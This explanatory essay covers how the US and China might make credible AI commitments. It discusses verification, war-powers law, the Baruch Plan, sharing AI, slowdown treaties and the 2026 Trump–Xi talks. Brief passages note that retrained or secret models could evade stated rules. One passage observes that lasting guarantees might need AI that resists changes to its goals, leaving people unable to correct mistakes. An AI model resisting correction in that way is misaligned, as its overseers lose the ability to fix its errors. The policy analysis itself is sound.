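Developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. A Chinese official could read the document and test the public model, but could not see the models on American military networks. Anyone who has a model's files can cheaply retrain it to ignore a rule. To be confident that American models would respect its sovereignty, China would have to know that nobody had altered them and that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking most of the AI chips in the United States.

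Chips could also have built-in limits on what they will run, but engineers might need several years to develop them. Even then, an AI system that could not design weapons might make discoveries in physics or chemistry that the armed forces could use to build them.

A law is much easier to check. Patell and Guest want Congress to require consultation before any first strike and to close the loopholes that let presidents hide covert operations from most of its members. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A rival also might not expect a new law to stop a president from attacking, since American presidents bombed Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without asking Congress for permission.

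Some of the paper's ideas are far more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build missiles that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. These would be easier to build than weapons that fire only in self-defence, because they would only have to detect their location. A self-defence weapon would have to determine who had started the war, and both sides would have reason to deceive it.

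| Measure | What a rival could check | What it would still have to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| War-powers law | The text and the votes | Presidents who ignore it, and secret operations |
| Sovereignty rule in a model's specification | The published rule and the public model | Retrained or secret models |
| Limits built into chips | The chips that inspectors can examine | Chips that nobody declared |
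| Chips held abroad | How many there are and whether they work | Whether the United States has enough chips at home |
| Missiles with geographical limits | Sample missiles | New missiles without the limits |

The measures that are easiest to check are mostly the easiest to reverse. The stronger ones need inspectors, and some carry risks. New rules about AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons would soon be ready. A guarantee that lasted through several generations of AI would need systems that resist changes to their goals, so people might be unable to correct a mistake.

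### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. An international authority would control the world's uranium mines and most dangerous nuclear plants and inspect every country. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

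This sequence would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and admit inspectors while only the United States had atomic bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, which would have required the United States to take the risk first. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and work out how to enforce the ban afterwards.

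The Soviet Union also had little reason to trust an authority under the United Nations, where the United States usually had a majority. On 1 July, during the talks, the American military tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December. A few days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

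Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. He already had a bomb project and expected it to succeed, and a state that expects to catch up has less reason to accept permanent limits. Even if the United States had disarmed first, its scientists would have known how to build another bomb. A state leading in AI would have a similar advantage, since it could delete its best model and later train a new one.

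An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by taking effect in small steps. If the United States and China each moved a tenth of their chips to monitored sites every few months, neither would lose much if the other stopped. But the United States has far more chips, so it would keep its lead if both countries moved equal percentages and lose it if both were held to equal totals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had to settle a similar question about battleships, and Japan resented the ratio it set.

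### Sharing AI or keeping a balance

A leading state could reassure its rivals by never getting far enough ahead to threaten them. This would remove the main motive for preventive war, but it would not make AI developers more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams took the fewest safety precautions when their capabilities were close. A balance between rivals therefore needs an agreement on safety too, or it may reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of losing control of AI.

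The leader could also share the benefits of AI so that other countries were content to stay behind. But it could break a promise to share future benefits, as it could any other promise, and the American order of June 2026 showed how suddenly a government can cut off foreign access to AI. Other countries would get more security from things the leader could not take back, such as copies of models or chips on their own soil.

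A leading state that shared its AI with other countries would be unable to stop them from misusing it. Canada helped India build a research reactor in the 1950s, for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Sharing what AI produces, such as new medicines, would be safer than sharing the AI itself, but would leave other countries dependent on the leader.

Rivals would build advanced AI together in a joint project. The best-known precedent between great powers is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that grew out of talks between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. China, Russia, the United States and the European Union are all members, and they kept working together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But the reactor is still unfinished, and governments would find it much harder to pool a technology that might decide a war than one that threatens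 nobody. A joint project also would not end the race unless governments closed their own projects.

If Washington and Beijing each had a veto over a joint AI system, neither could use it against the other, but they could still agree to use it against everyone else. For a country like Brazil or Indonesia, a Chinese-American partnership with a monopoly on superintelligence might be little better than a single hegemon. Giving more governments a veto would help, but each one added would make it harder to reach decisions.

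### Could states agree to slow down?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty to stop the most dangerous AI development. It would let people keep using today's safe applications but ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The researchers think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

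The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (also known as Plan A), a scenario published in July 2026, describes a less complete halt, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its "linchpin". According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the regime would open up AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and prevent any state from suddenly turning a large data centre into a superintelligence project.

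Even with this slowdown, change would be extremely fast by historical standards. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, economic growth would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Small differences between countries could grow into large ones within a few years, so the plan's promise to spread AI widely would matter as much as the delay.

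A limit on computing power alone could not last until 2040. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two after ten years. If the treaty slowed that improvement so that the computing power needed fell by only a fifth each year, the model would still need about 11,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. This is a strong reason to restrict research as well as chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, even though research is harder to monitor.

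Imperfect inspectors can still catch cheating that takes a long time. Suppose they have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They would have a 93% chance of finding one that takes a year, but only a 49% chance of finding one that takes three months. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic therefore makes verification harder by giving inspectors less time, and a treaty would be easier to enforce if it started before AI research became much faster.

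Some arms control agreements have worked and others have failed. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of it for 13 years. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspecting a data centre would be more like inspecting the missile factory, but a team looking for better algorithms would be easier to hide, as the Soviet biologists were. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments. Each side would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the monitoring AI.

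The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2026 that governments hold a global convention to write rules for a period of very rapid AI progress. They could agree now on what would trigger the convention and who would attend. This would commit them to less today than a treaty would, and they would have better evidence by the time they met. But fair terms are easier to agree on while nobody knows who will win, and if governments waited too long, one country might already be far ahead and have little reason to compromise.

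Niall Ferguson also wants an agreement soon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he compares the AI race to the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. He thinks less competition between the superpowers would also reduce pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly.

History offers some evidence that a leading state can accept limits on its power. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communication line and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The United States accepted the ban when it had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the ban did not threaten the American lead, and other countries could detect such tests from a distance. The negotiators left out underground tests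 because they could not agree on inspections.

The US government does not yet have the means to inspect its own country's AI companies. Ferguson puts the budget of the government's centre for AI standards at $10 million, less than a top researcher might earn. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. American negotiators would find it hard to demand compulsory checks in China that American companies do not face at home.

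### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their governments held the first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed on further dialogue and an incident channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts of the agreement. The texts are almost identical, but the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". Trump prefers that term for all AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about systems that far exceed human abilities.

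The agreement leaves a lot open. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that a week before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without those details settled, a warning may not reach someone who has the authority to act and knows what to do.

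In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement goes beyond the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it does not restrict how capable either country's AI may become, and neither side can easily check whether the other's officers are making decisions or just approving what a machine recommends. In Patell and Guest's terms it is close to cheap talk, though they also argue that regular meetings give governments a place to negotiate stronger commitments.

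Neither government has stopped competing. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Trump told the other leaders there that he opposed global rules that could control AI. Xi asked for coordination on safety and human control of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions to test the relationship. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

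China's proposals are mostly about sharing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which the United States supported. The new organisation in Shanghai continues this approach. These proposals would weaken an American monopoly, which suits China because it is behind, but they could still benefit the countries that would receive the help.

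China has been less willing to accept limits on its power. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, and its nuclear arsenal has kept growing. Verifying an AI slowdown would require inspectors in both countries' data centres, and neither government has publicly offered to admit the other's inspectors.
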